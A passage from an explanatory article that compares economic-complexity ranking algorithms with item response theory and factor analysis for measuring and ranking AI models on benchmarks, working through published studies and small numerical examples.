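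Supporters of fitness, such as Pietronero and colleagues, have been open about its dependence on diversification. Servedio and colleagues show that in their stabilized version, a country's fitness depends, to a first approximation, on the number of products it exports. This doesn't show what the later rounds of the algorithm add to a simple count.

Other features of the trade data did not follow from the totals. Saracco and colleagues found that countries had fewer exports in common than the random tables predicted, although some groups had far more. The number of products that France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom all exported was about four standard deviations above the prediction. The excess was even larger for South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

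Straka, Caldarelli and Saracco (2017), in *Grand canonical validation of the bipartite International Trade Network*, ran such a test on every pair of countries, using data on 1,131 products from 1995 to 2010. They linked two countries only if the pair had significantly more exports in common than the totals predicted, after correcting for the large number of comparisons. The links formed four stable clusters: developed countries, newly industrialized countries, developing countries in Africa and South America, and exporters of raw materials such as oil.

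They also found that developed countries concentrate on complex products more than their totals imply. Revealed comparative advantage may have produced some of this pattern, but a table of passes and failures would avoid that problem. The same test on AI models would show which models pass the same tasks more often than their overall strength predicts.

### The method of reflections as a ranking of test-takers

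Chen and colleagues instead study how to rank people by their answers to multiple-choice questions when there is no answer key. Their table has one row per person and one column per answer option, with a 1 where the person chose that option. In their AvgHITS procedure, a person's score is the average weight of the options that person chose, and an option's weight is the average score of the people who chose it.

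These are the equations of the method of reflections, with people in place of countries and options in place of products. Combining the two steps gives the matrix W explained earlier, but for people instead of countries. Like the economists, Chen and colleagues use its second eigenvector, which in economics is standardized to give the Economic Complexity Index.

They prove that this eigenvector puts people in the correct order if their answers are perfectly consistent, meaning that a better test-taker never chooses a worse option on any question. In that case, sorting the rows by ability puts the people who chose a given option in an unbroken block. The theorem also requires that no other order of the rows has this property, except the reverse, and that all rows have the same total.

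An ordinary pass/fail table violates the last condition because stronger models have more ones. Giving each task two columns, one for passes and one for failures, fixes this because every model then has a single 1 per task. With this change, a perfectly nested table without ties meets all the conditions.

A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose four AI models take three tasks and pass 3, 2, 1 and 0 of them in a perfectly nested pattern. With failures coded as columns of their own, the entries of W, multiplied by 18, are:

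| | 3 passes | 2 passes | 1 pass | 0 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 passes | 11 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 passes | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 pass | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 0 passes | 0 | 2 | 5 | 11 |

The entries get smaller with distance from the diagonal, because models further apart in ability have fewer results in common. Chen and colleagues show that, under the theorem's conditions, the entries never grow with this distance.

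The proof then tracks the gaps between neighboring scores instead of the scores. Each round of averaging computes new gaps from the old ones. Here, the new gap between the top two models is (6 × first gap + 4 × second gap + 2 × third gap) / 18. These weights are all positive, and the pattern in W guarantees that the weights can never be negative.

By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a matrix without negative entries has a leading eigenvector without negative entries. The pattern of gaps that shrinks most slowly therefore has no negative gaps, so the corresponding scores never reverse direction. This pattern comes from the second eigenvector of W, because the first eigenvector gives identical scores, which have no gaps. In the example, the second eigenvector is 3, 1, −1, −3, which gives the correct order.

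Perfect consistency is also an extreme case of item response theory. As discrimination grows without limit, a model's chance of passing a task becomes 0% if its ability is below the task's difficulty and 100% if it is above. In this case, the Economic Complexity Index and item response theory rank models in the same order. For pass/fail results, counting passes also gives this order, so the theorem is more useful when nobody knows the right answers.

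The eigenvector gives an order but doesn't show which end is stronger. Chen and colleagues compare the top and bottom tenths and treat the group whose members agree more as the stronger, assuming that able people converge on the right answer while weak ones guess. With pass/fail data, one can check which end passes more tasks.

The theorem does not apply to inconsistent tables such as the four-model table, where C passes t5, which A fails, but fails t3, which A passes. With failures coded as columns, the second eigenvector is 1 for A, 0.38 for B, and −0.69 for both C and D. C has moved up from last place, but only to a tie with D, although C passes three tasks and D passes one.

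### Does model B or model C rank higher?

B and C differ only in their third pass, which is on t3 for B and on t5 for C. The methods disagree about which of these is worth more:

| Method | What decides between B and C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch model | Number of tasks passed | Tie |
| Two-parameter model | Discrimination of t3 and t5 | B probably ahead |
| Economic Complexity Index | Similarity to A | B ahead |
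| Fitness | Complexity of t3 and t5 | C ahead |

The Rasch model ties B and C even though it accounts for difficulty. It estimates that t5 is harder than t3, so passing t5 counts more for C than passing t3 does for B. But C also failed the easier t3, which counts more against C than failing t5 does against B. These two effects cancel out exactly.

The two-parameter model weights each pass by the task's discrimination. *IRT Scoring and the Principle of Consistent Order* (Lacourly, San Martín and colleagues, 2018) shows that the estimated ability depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the tasks passed. B therefore ranks above C if t3 discriminates better than t5.

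The correlation between passing a task and the number of other tasks passed is 0.30 for t3 but −0.26 for t5, because A, the strongest model, fails t5. A two-parameter model would therefore probably give t5 a low weight, although four models are far too few to estimate discrimination reliably.

C's Fitness score rises because of the same fact. B is the weakest model to pass t3, which limits that task's complexity, while t5's complexity depends only on C. Servedio and colleagues defend giving a sole exporter full credit by comparing it to a monopoly, whose owner gets the whole benefit. That makes sense for a country's competitive position, but an AI model doesn't become more capable because other models fail a task.

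The right reading depends on why A failed t5. If the answer key is wrong, or if C guessed, t5 deserves little or no weight and the two-parameter model is closer to the truth. If t5 needs a capability that C has and A lacks, a low weight is still reasonable for a scale of the ability the other tasks measure, but it hides the most interesting result in the table. In that case, Fitness credits C for having something unusual but doesn't show that it is a separate capability. If t5 is a hard task that A failed by bad luck, its low discrimination is an accident of a small table, and the Rasch model's tie is the fairest result.

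Weighting questions by discrimination can rank a student below someone they outperformed, even in a large table. Lacourly and colleagues examined 63,498 students who took the same 75-question form of Chile's 2016 university admission test in mathematics. They looked for pairs in which one student had at least as many correct answers as the other, and on harder questions, yet received a lower ability estimate from the two-parameter model. They found that 97.7% of students ranked above at least one person who had outperformed them in this sense, and one student ranked above 21,054 such people.

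Lacourly and colleagues doubt that such scoring is fair, but the differences were usually small. Among students with 20 correct answers, the average advantage was 0.14 points and the largest was 0.70, on a scale from about −2.5 to 4.2. It is also reasonable to give a question less weight, however hard it is, if confusing wording makes it discriminate poorly. Fitness can never produce such a reversal if one measures difficulty by the algorithm's own complexity scores, because it adds up the complexities of the tasks passed. For the same reason, if few models pass a task because it is flawed, Fitness can't discount it.

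### Uncertainty, missing results, fit and speed

An item response model gives a probability for every result, so the precision of its estimates can be calculated. In the fitted table above, A's ability is 1.6 points higher than B's, but the standard error of this difference is about 1.8, even assuming the difficulties are known exactly. Three informative tasks are too few to establish that A is stronger. The fitness scores of 2.42 and 0.61 look decisive by comparison because the algorithm doesn't report any uncertainty. Simulating tables from a Rasch fit, as Saracco and colleagues did for trade, would provide a margin of error.

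Item response models also handle missing results more easily than the economists' algorithms, which count gaps as failures unless someone fills them first. If an AI model never took a task, the item response calculation skips that result, and the difficulties of the remaining tasks put AI models that took different tests on the same scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this to compare AI models that have few benchmarks in common. Neither approach corrects for a laboratory that publishes only its good results.

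The Rasch model predicts how often two AI models should succeed on the same tasks, so test results can also show that it is wrong. In the fitted table, A and C should have 0.74 passes in common on average, but they have none. Three tasks are too few for this to mean anything. If A and C had no passes in common across 300 tasks when the Rasch model predicted 74, a single ability would clearly not be enough to explain the results. The economists' algorithms make no such predictions and return a ranking whether or not the table supports one.

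Speed hardly matters when choosing between the method of reflections and the Rasch model. Each round of the method of reflections goes through the table once. The Rasch model is also quick to fit because, as De Bie points out, rows with the same total share a single value, and so do columns. The table of 1,348 models and 5,761 questions described earlier can have at most 1,349 different column totals, so there are at most 1,349 different difficulties to estimate.

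The small number of AI models is a more serious constraint. The Chilean researchers could estimate each question's discrimination from 63,498 answers. The table of 18 models and 154 programming tasks described earlier has only 18 results per task, and a single lucky or unlucky result could reverse the order of two models like B and C. In a table that small, the Rasch model's simple count of passes is safer than weighting passes by discrimination.

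## Which method does better in direct tests?

Two studies compare algorithms similar to the economists' with item response models. Zhang and colleagues scored 30 language models with Empirical Interaction Propagation, which passes scores back and forth between models and questions much as the fitness-complexity algorithm does. Chen and colleagues used simulated answers to test HITSnDIFFs, which ranks test-takers by the same eigenvector as the Economic Complexity Index. Both papers report that the new algorithm usually outperforms the alternatives. But the item response models in the first study seem to have worked badly, and in the second, counting correct answers did better than HITSnDIFFs on the most realistic simulated exam.

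### Difficulty from failures

Let f(i) be the number of tasks that model i fails and, as before, u(t) the number of models that pass task t. Empirical Interaction Propagation repeats two steps:

difficulty(t) = 0.85 × Σ competency(i) / f(i), summed over the models i that fail task t, + 0.15 / number of tasks

competency(i) = 0.85 × Σ difficulty(t) / u(t), summed over the tasks t that model i passes, + 0.15 / number of models

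Each model's competency is divided equally among the tasks it fails, and each task's difficulty is divided equally among the models that pass it. A task is therefore difficult if strong models fail it, especially strong models that fail little else. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question that 15 models failed. GPT-4o's failure contributed 33% of the question's difficulty, about 25 times as much as the failure of the weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B.

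Fitness-complexity uses passes instead, and a single pass by a weak model is enough to give a task low complexity. It also credits every model that passes a task with the task's full complexity, whereas the other method divides the credit among them.

The factor 0.85 is called damping. Each step spreads 15% of the total score evenly, which guarantees that the scores converge to the same answer from any starting point and keeps every score above zero. The exact factor matters little, since the model rankings for values from 0.5 to 0.99 had a correlation of at least 0.99 with the undamped ranking.

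The algorithm first removes tasks that every model passes or every model fails. In the earlier table of four models and five tasks, this removes t1. The remaining four tasks give these scores:

| | Tasks passed | Fitness | Competency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 2.42 | 0.39 |
| Model B | 3 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Model C | 3 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |

C ranks first, although A passes more tasks. A fails only t5, so all the competency that A transfers goes to t5, making it the most difficult task (0.44, against 0.29 for t4). C is the only model that passes t5, so it gets all the credit for that task.

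In the earlier example, D's lucky guess sharply reduced the complexity of t4. Here, the difficulty of t4 falls only from 0.29 to 0.28, because D's failure had contributed so little to it. But D now gets half the credit for a difficult task, so its competency rises from 0.04 to 0.15, almost level with B's. Guessing by weak models therefore has little effect on the estimates of difficulty but can distort the ranking of the models.

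### The comparison with human judges

The paper's main result concerns the questions. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 people, two of the paper's authors and 18 students, to look at 70 pairs of questions and say which question in each pair was harder. Both questions came from the same subject, and people could skip pairs they felt unqualified to judge. The test therefore rests on at most 1,400 judgments. Zhang and colleagues took the majority view on each pair and counted how often each method agreed with it:

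| Method | Agreement with the majority | Pairs, if all 70 counted |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical Interaction Propagation | 90.0% | 63 |
| Number of models that fail the question | 62.9% | 44 |
| Item response model with three abilities | 52.9% | 37 |
| Two-parameter model | 51.4% | 36 |
| Rasch model | 50.0% | 35 |

With 70 pairs, the margin of error around 90% runs from about 81% to 95%, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead. Individual judges agreed with the algorithm much less often. The ten people whose results the paper lists separately agreed with it 37% to 74% of the time, with an average of 63%. This is consistent with 90% for the majority, because voting cancels out individual errors. If 20 people each independently agreed with the algorithm 63% of the time, their majority would agree with it about 88% of the time.

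The results for the item response models are harder to believe. On a complete table like this one, the Rasch model ranks questions by how many models fail them, so apart from ties, it should have matched the human majority as often as the count of failures did. But it did no better than chance and matched nine fewer pairs than the count did. Either ties were common or something went wrong in the fitting.

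The running times also suggest a problem with the software. Zhang and colleagues report that fitting the Rasch model took 1,783 seconds on an ordinary processor, while their own algorithm took about 0.05 seconds. But questions with the same total share one difficulty, so the Rasch model needs only 29 difficulties for 30 models, which a computer can estimate almost instantly.

Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, show that the choice of software matters. They fitted the two-parameter model to results from 2,211 language models on each of six benchmarks. A widely used program failed to converge on four of the benchmarks, while their own method worked on all six and ran at least 41 times as fast as the quickest alternative. In simulations, another common program estimated the questions' properties much less accurately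 than the other methods did.

Qu and colleagues also compared estimated difficulty with the five levels people had assigned to 500 mathematics problems. Using results from 140 models, they found that the median estimate generally rose with the human-assigned level, with exceptions such as the easiest level in geometry. Their test used different questions and models, so it can't show that a well-fitted item response model would reach 90% on the 70 pairs. But it suggests that a result near 50% reflects a fault in the comparison rather than a weakness of item response theory.

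The plain count of failures is therefore the more informative comparison, and Empirical Interaction Propagation outperformed it by 19 pairs. The gap is surprisingly large for two measures that both add up failures. The pairs may have been unusually close, so that small differences in weighting decided their order. If so, the lead would be smaller on pairs picked at random.

The result also depended on which models took the test. When Zhang and colleagues used only small, only medium or only large models, agreement with the human majority fell to between 39% and 64%. Most questions were too easy for the large models' results to distinguish between them, and the small and medium models completely failed more than 30% of the questions. In a mixed group, fewer than 3% of questions were that easy or that hard.

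Even perfect agreement about difficulty would not show that the algorithm had recovered a capability, because two questions can get the same difficulty score for different reasons, such as needing long calculations or obscure facts. Human judges also didn't assess the ranking of the AI models, and Zhang and colleagues had no independent measure of the models' ability, like the player ratings used in the chess study to check fitness.

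### A small model that outranks a better one

The ranking of models was close to the ranking by plain accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.849 in the main text and 0.876 in an appendix. This measure is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so roughly 30 of the 435 pairs of models are in opposite orders. No model moved by more than four places.

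Most of the disagreement was among the weakest models. The correlation was 0.87 among the ten most accurate models but only 0.47 among the ten least accurate. For example, Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, answered 20.2% of the questions correctly but ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which answered 30.5% correctly. Zhang and colleagues explain that Qwen2-0.5B solved 5.5% of the hard questions and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite only 2.4%, and they present this as a strength that accuracy doesn't show.

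Guessing is at least as plausible an explanation. About 64% of the questions come from three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, with up to ten options, and HellaSwag and GPQA, with four. Random guessing on these would produce about 3,900 correct answers, or 11% of the whole set, which is more than half the number Qwen2-0.5B got right. Guessing would also be expected to produce a 5.5% success rate on hard questions if about half of them had ten options.

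DeepSeek-Chat-Lite could do worse than a model that guesses at random without being less capable. Hard multiple-choice questions often have a plausible wrong answer, and a model that understands enough to be misled by it will choose it more often than a guesser will. When the guesser happens to be right, the algorithm gives it extra credit both because the question is difficult and because few other models share the credit. A model that is the only one to solve a question gets ten times as much credit for it as it would if ten models had solved it.

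Other small models show the same pattern. Qwen2-0.5B scored 31.2, on a scale where the best model has 100, while gemma-2-2b scored 24.7 despite answering about 1,270 more questions correctly. This doesn't prove that guessing was responsible, since small models can have real strengths. Zhang and colleagues could check by ranking the models only on the mathematics questions that require a written answer, or by shuffling the options and testing whether Qwen2-0.5B solves the same hard questions again.

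### Stability and a simulated test

Zhang and colleagues stress that their ranking barely changes when models are added or removed. After they removed 15 of the 30 models at random, the remaining models' ranks had an average correlation of 0.993 with their original ranks, and the questions' ranks had a correlation of 0.938. Adding two copies of each of the ten weakest models left the top 20 unchanged.

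This is reassuring for an algorithm in which every score depends on the others, but it is no advantage over accuracy, since a model's accuracy doesn't depend on the other models. Adding copies of weak models is also an easy test. In the four-model table, adding a single copy of C moves C from first place to second, because C and its copy then share the credit for t5.

Only 2% of the 35,550 questions had to be left out because all or none of the models solved them. On a new and difficult benchmark, such as the web-search test described earlier, the share could be more than half. The first model to solve one of the omitted questions would get all the credit for it, whether it did so through a new ability or a lucky guess.

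Since nobody knows the true ranking of real models, Zhang and colleagues also invented five models and 100 questions. Two of the models each solved 85 questions, but the first solved five hard ones and the second solved four. They defined the first as better, and only their method put all five models in the intended order. The test is circular because the intended order and the algorithm both reward success on harder questions. A difference of one question in 100 would also usually be noise.

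One rival method in this test, the item response model with three abilities, had a more basic flaw. It gives each AI model three numbers, which Zhang and colleagues combined by treating them as an arrow and measuring its length. The length is the same whether the numbers are positive or negative, so an AI model far below average in everything gets the same score as one equally far above. This probably explains why the method gave the highest score to a model with 61 correct answers and the lowest to one with 85.

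### Recovering a known ranking

Chen and colleagues knew the true ranking in most of their tests because they simulated the test-takers. In the standard design, 100 test-takers answer 100 multiple-choice questions with three options each. Each test-taker has one ability, drawn at random, and an item response model determines how likely they are to choose each option. The algorithm receives only the choices, and its accuracy is the rank correlation between its ranking and the true one.

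Three item response models generated the answers. The first has a single discrimination for each question, the second has one for each option, and the third adds random guessing. The competing methods included ABH, an older eigenvector method, and four methods that give more weight to answers from reliable people. Two others were given extra information. One had the answer key and counted each person's correct answers, and the other was an item response program that was given how good each option was.

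When Chen and colleagues varied the number of questions, HITSnDIFFs matched or beat all of these other methods on all three kinds of data. It also did well when people skipped questions at random. The item response program did poorly on the data with guessing because it had no guessing parameter. An item response model with wrong assumptions can therefore do worse than an eigenvector method, even on data generated by another item response model.

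A method without the answer key could do as well as counting correct answers, probably partly because better test-takers in these simulations also tend to choose better wrong answers. Counting correct answers discards this information, as does recording AI results only as passes and failures.

The advantage disappeared on a more realistic exam. Chen and colleagues simulated new students using published estimates of difficulty, discrimination and guessing for the 40 questions of the American Experience test, which 2,692 students had taken. The simulated data recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong. HITSnDIFFs beat the other methods that lacked the answer key, but did worse than the two that had it, the count of correct answers and the item response program. The comparison with those two matters most to AI testers, because they normally have an answer key.

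The method also did worse than the two better-informed methods when there were few test-takers, which is the usual situation with AI models, and its accuracy fell when questions did little to separate strong test-takers from weak ones. When questions were very hard and nobody guessed, it ranked people in roughly the reverse of their true order. The weakest people all chose the same wrong answer, and the algorithm ranked them highly because they agreed. An answer key would prevent this error.

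The theorem described earlier guarantees that HITSnDIFFs finds the right order when answers are perfectly consistent. ABH has the same guarantee, but its accuracy dropped quickly once the answers contained noise, so the guarantee can't be why HITSnDIFFs does well on noisy data.

Chen and colleagues report strong results on one simulated dataset patterned on language-model tests, in which the most discriminating questions are either easy or hard. However, that dataset had 100 independent test-takers, while a real table of AI models often has fewer, many of them closely related.

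Chen and colleagues also used six real datasets, in which 36 to 111 people answered 20 to 36 questions on subjects such as medicine and Pokémon. No true ranking existed for these people, so the standard was the number of questions each person answered correctly. Two of the rival methods did slightly better than HITSnDIFFs on average, although HITSnDIFFs was far ahead on two of the six datasets. Because the standard was itself a count of correct answers, these datasets can't show that any method is better than counting.

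### The effect of repeated runs

A larger comparison suggests that the choice of method often makes little difference. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) ran 20 reasoning models 80 times on each of 120 competition mathematics problems, 30 from each of four benchmarks. They ranked the models with 72 methods, including item response models, voting rules and methods related to PageRank. They did not test either of the economists' algorithms.

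With all 80 runs, the other methods had an average Kendall correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking by accuracy, depending on the benchmark. Between 19 and 34 of them gave exactly the same order. Some voting rules and methods that gave extra weight to difficult questions differed most, with correlations as low as 0.68.

With one run per question, even the best method had an average correlation of only 0.78 to 0.86 with the 80-run accuracy ranking on the separate benchmarks. On these tests, using a single run therefore changed the ranking more than switching methods usually did. Someone with a limited budget would probably gain more from repeating the test than from replacing a simple average with a more complex algorithm.

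The comparison can't show that any method is better than accuracy, because accuracy was the standard. But Hariri and colleagues also measured how well each method's single-run ranking matched its own 80-run ranking. A version of the Rasch model that ranks AI models by a cautious estimate of their ability was the most consistent on three of the four benchmarks. On the combined data, a voting rule called Nanson's method was the most consistent, but it agreed with accuracy less than many other methods did. A method can be consistent and still rank models differently from accuracy, which is another reason not to read too much into the stability of Empirical Interaction Propagation.

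### Prediction and separate capabilities

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested whether their scores predict results the algorithm hasn't seen. They could have hidden some cells of the table and predicted them, as Utkovski and colleagues did with exports. Item response models already have a rule that turns a model's score and a task's score into a chance of success, but Empirical Interaction Propagation and fitness-complexity would need one before their scores could be tested this way. The test would need no human judges or invented ranking, and it would show whether Qwen2-0.5B's success on some hard questions predicts success on others.

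The studies also don't test whether an algorithm can separate one capability from another. Every simulated person in Chen and colleagues' experiments has a single ability, and Empirical Interaction Propagation gives each model a single score. A simulation could test this by giving some models arithmetic ability and others coding ability, as in the first invented table, and then checking whether the algorithm finds two groups of tasks.

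## What have item response theory and factor analysis found in language models?

Researchers have counted from one to eight hidden abilities in the test results of language models. They agree much more widely that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but they disagree about how to describe the differences that a model's overall performance doesn't explain.

Most counts of models' abilities come from factor analysis, which can give each model several scores, unlike the two economic complexity algorithms. Researchers have mainly used item response theory to place models on a single scale, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, although some versions of the theory measure several abilities.

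### How factor analysis works

Suppose many AI models take two mathematics tests and two coding tests. Scores on tests of the same subject have a correlation of 0.73, and scores on tests of different subjects have a correlation of 0.55. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would produce these correlations. It treats each standardized score as a weighted sum:

score(i, t) = L(t, 1) × f(i, 1) + L(t, 2) × f(i, 2) + … + e(i, t)

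Here f(i, 1) is model i's level on the first factor, and L(t, 1), the loading of test t on that factor, is how strongly the factor affects the test. The last term, e, covers effects specific to one test, such as confusing instructions. Principal component analysis, a similar method, lacks this term, so these effects end up in its components.

Two different sets of loadings fit the example equally well:

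| | Solution 1: overall level | Solution 1: mathematics versus coding | Solution 2: mathematics | Solution 2: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each mathematics test | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Each coding test | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.78 |

If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the sum, over the factors, of the products of their loadings. In solution 1, two mathematics tests have a correlation of 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.73. A mathematics test and a coding test have loadings of opposite sign on the second factor, so their correlation is 0.80 × 0.80 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.55. Solution 2 gives the same two correlations. In both solutions, the factors explain 73% of the variance in each test (its communality), and the other 27% is unique to the test.

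Both fit because they describe the same points using different axes. Each test is a point whose coordinates are its two loadings, and turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the coordinates without moving the points. Turning the axes is called rotation. No amount of data on these four tests could determine which rotation is right, so researchers usually choose one that makes most loadings either large or close to zero, because the factors are then easier to name.

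Some rotations also let the factors correlate. In the example, each test could then have a loading of 0.85 on its own subject and zero on the other, with a correlation of 0.75 between mathematical and coding ability. A general ability behind both could explain that correlation. The results of the same four tests therefore fit either one general ability with a specialty or two related abilities.

Researchers must also decide how many factors to keep. They usually look at the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how much variance each successive pattern explains, in units of one test's variance. The eigenvalues here are 2.83, 0.63, 0.27 and 0.27, which add up to 4 because there are four tests. Kaiser's rule is to keep patterns with an eigenvalue above 1, which gives one factor. Parallel analysis keeps patterns whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random tables of the same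 size. The second eigenvalue of a random table is about 1, so this method also gives one factor. A rule that the factors must cover 85% of the variance gives two, since the first pattern covers 71% and the first two cover 86.5%. Only this last rule gives the two factors needed to reproduce the example's correlations exactly.

### Three abilities, or one general ability

The first application to language models came from Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analyzed 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose three factors by the Hull method, which weighs how well a solution fits against how simple it is, and named the factors after the tasks with the highest loadings:

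- comprehension, which explained 33% of the variance and affected tasks such as summarizing news articles and answering questions about books
- language modeling, which explained 31% and affected tasks such as predicting the next piece of a text
- reasoning, which explained 17% and affected mathematics and pattern-matching tasks

Burnell and colleagues concluded that language models' capabilities are not monolithic. A second, Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced three similar groups of tasks. But the data were limited. Each of the 351 correlations among the 27 tasks was based on at most 29 models, 21 of which came from three companies. The factor solution scored 0.70 on a standard index of fit, and researchers usually require at least 0.90.

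The language modeling factor may also partly reflect how developers trained the models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had a correlation of −0.50 with this factor and 0.44 with the reasoning factor. Tuned models might predict raw text less well because tuning moved them away from it. A factor can therefore reappear in similar data without being an ability in the ordinary sense.

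In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started from a theory of human intelligence and assigned 12 tests to four human abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialized knowledge. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers decide beforehand which tests belong to which factor and then check how well the data fit.

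Their data came from a public leaderboard with 3,862 models, many of them near-copies. They removed models with almost identical scores, then models of the same size with similar names, which left 591. Looser filters that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models gave very similar results.

Kearns reports that the four human abilities did not fit the data. A better solution had a general factor that affected every test, plus a narrower factor that combined specialized knowledge with reading and writing. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73. For human cognitive tests, Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation at 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor's share of the variance at 40% to 50%.

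The leaderboard mixed models of very different sizes, and larger models did better on most tests. That alone raises the correlations between tests, so the correlations don't mean that language models have a more general kind of intelligence than people do. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or something more like accumulated expertise.

### Eight skills

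Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors using Kaiser's rule and the 85% threshold. Two language models helped name the factors, which include long-document comprehension, specialized knowledge, and social and ethical judgment.

The factors did not always group tasks by their apparent subject. GPQA and TriviaQA both consist of factual questions, but they loaded mainly on different factors. A summarization task shared a factor with symbolic mathematics, and Maimon and colleagues suggest that both reward exactness. If they are right, the analysis found a similarity that isn't apparent from the task names. Finding such similarities is also the main attraction of the economists' methods.

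However, some factors are weaker than others. Several have loadings above 0.8, but the highest positive loading on the social and ethical judgment factor is 0.38, for a task about offensive comments. The factor therefore explains only about 14% of the variance in that task, which is weak evidence that models have a separate capacity for ethical judgment.

Maimon and colleagues tested whether the factors were stable by removing 30% of the models at random and repeating the analysis. The factors rotated by less than 14 degrees, a small change. When they used six or seven factors instead of eight, some skills merged or disappeared. They describe eight as a compromise between statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation, and don't claim it is the one correct number.

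Maimon and colleagues also compared their results with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ranking. The correlation was only 0.28 for principal component analysis, which they count in favor of factor analysis. But it was about 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores. The eight scores may explain why two models with the same Arena rating differ, but on this evidence they aren't a better way to produce an overall ranking.

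### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns suspected that the general factor in earlier studies mostly reflected model size, meaning the number of parameters, or adjustable values, inside a model. He analyzed 4,395 models' scores on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, and parallel analysis indicated five factors. In an ordinary factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors together, and model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that largest factor.

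Model size explains only part of the correlation between the groups of questions. When Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size would predict, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Models of the same size therefore still differ in overall performance, perhaps because of their training data or methods.

Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences each hidden capability and the capabilities influence the scores. It also replaces each score with a form of log-odds:

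new score = log[(score − c) / (1 − score)]

Here c is the score expected from guessing. The formula stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale. If guessing gives 20%, a rise from 90% to 98% counts for 1.7 units, nearly as much as the 1.9 units for a rise from 30% to 60%.

With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. The disappearance came from the change of scale rather than from separating size from capability, since the log-odds scores without the size variable gave nearly the same shares, 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns nevertheless takes it as evidence that a general ability is an illusion created by size.

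The three factors also remained related to model size, and each began to rise at a larger size than the one before. The first affected simple tasks such as counting objects, the second tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third tasks that require keeping track of several steps. Kearns interprets the factors as different capabilities, but they could also be, at least partly, three levels of difficulty, because tasks that only large models can do will correlate with one another whatever skills they require.

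A prediction test gave the new method some support. Kearns hid each group of questions in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the lower four-fifths of scores to predict the top fifth. The new method's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. The gap between the first two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single group of questions about the timing of events.

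### A general factor and six benchmarks

Whole-benchmark scores can't show whether a benchmark's questions measure the same thing. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. It repeatedly samples questions and compares six possible structures. These include one general factor, six uncorrelated factors (one per benchmark), six correlated factors, and a "bifactor" structure with one general factor and six benchmark factors, all uncorrelated with one another.

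They preferred the bifactor structure. They tested prediction by measuring how often each structure gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one, in data not used to fit it. The bifactor structure did so about 95% of the time, against 90% for a single factor. Six unrelated factors predicted just as well but reproduced the correlations less accurately. A more flexible version, in which the benchmark factors could correlate, reproduced the correlations best but fell to 77% on prediction, a typical sign that a statistical model has fitted noise.

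The benchmark factors don't necessarily represent six capabilities. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well, so belonging to the same benchmark explains only part of what questions have in common. Hardy and colleagues also found that some pairs of questions remained related under every structure, which they treat as a threat to using the benchmarks for measurement.

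They also divided the variance in benchmark scores by source:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences in difficulty between benchmarks | 43.1% |
| Who contributed the model | 8.6% |
| Architecture, meaning the model's basic design | 4.2% |
| Type of tuning or deployment | 1.9% |

The rest came from combinations of these sources and from unexplained variation. Differences in difficulty affect all models, so they matter little for a ranking. Excluding them raises the contributor's share to about 15%. Hardy and colleagues caution that this share is not random noise, since contributors use different training data and methods. They also caution against treating it as a measure of anyone's skill, because the category also reflects things like missing documentation.

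The choice of score mattered most at the top of the ranking. Ranking models by the general factor gave a correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's own ranking, and about 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there. But only one of the models in its top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Nobody has independently established that the general factor gives the more accurate ranking.

Models with a chat template, a standard format for conversations that usually goes with instruction tuning, scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to instruction following but 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a reasoning test. The second effect varied a lot between samples of questions. If it is real, the same training practice could improve one ability and weaken another while hardly changing the model's overall score.

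### Recent models and the effect of release dates

Analyses of more recent models have tended to find a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. It accounts for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark has a loading above 0.76.

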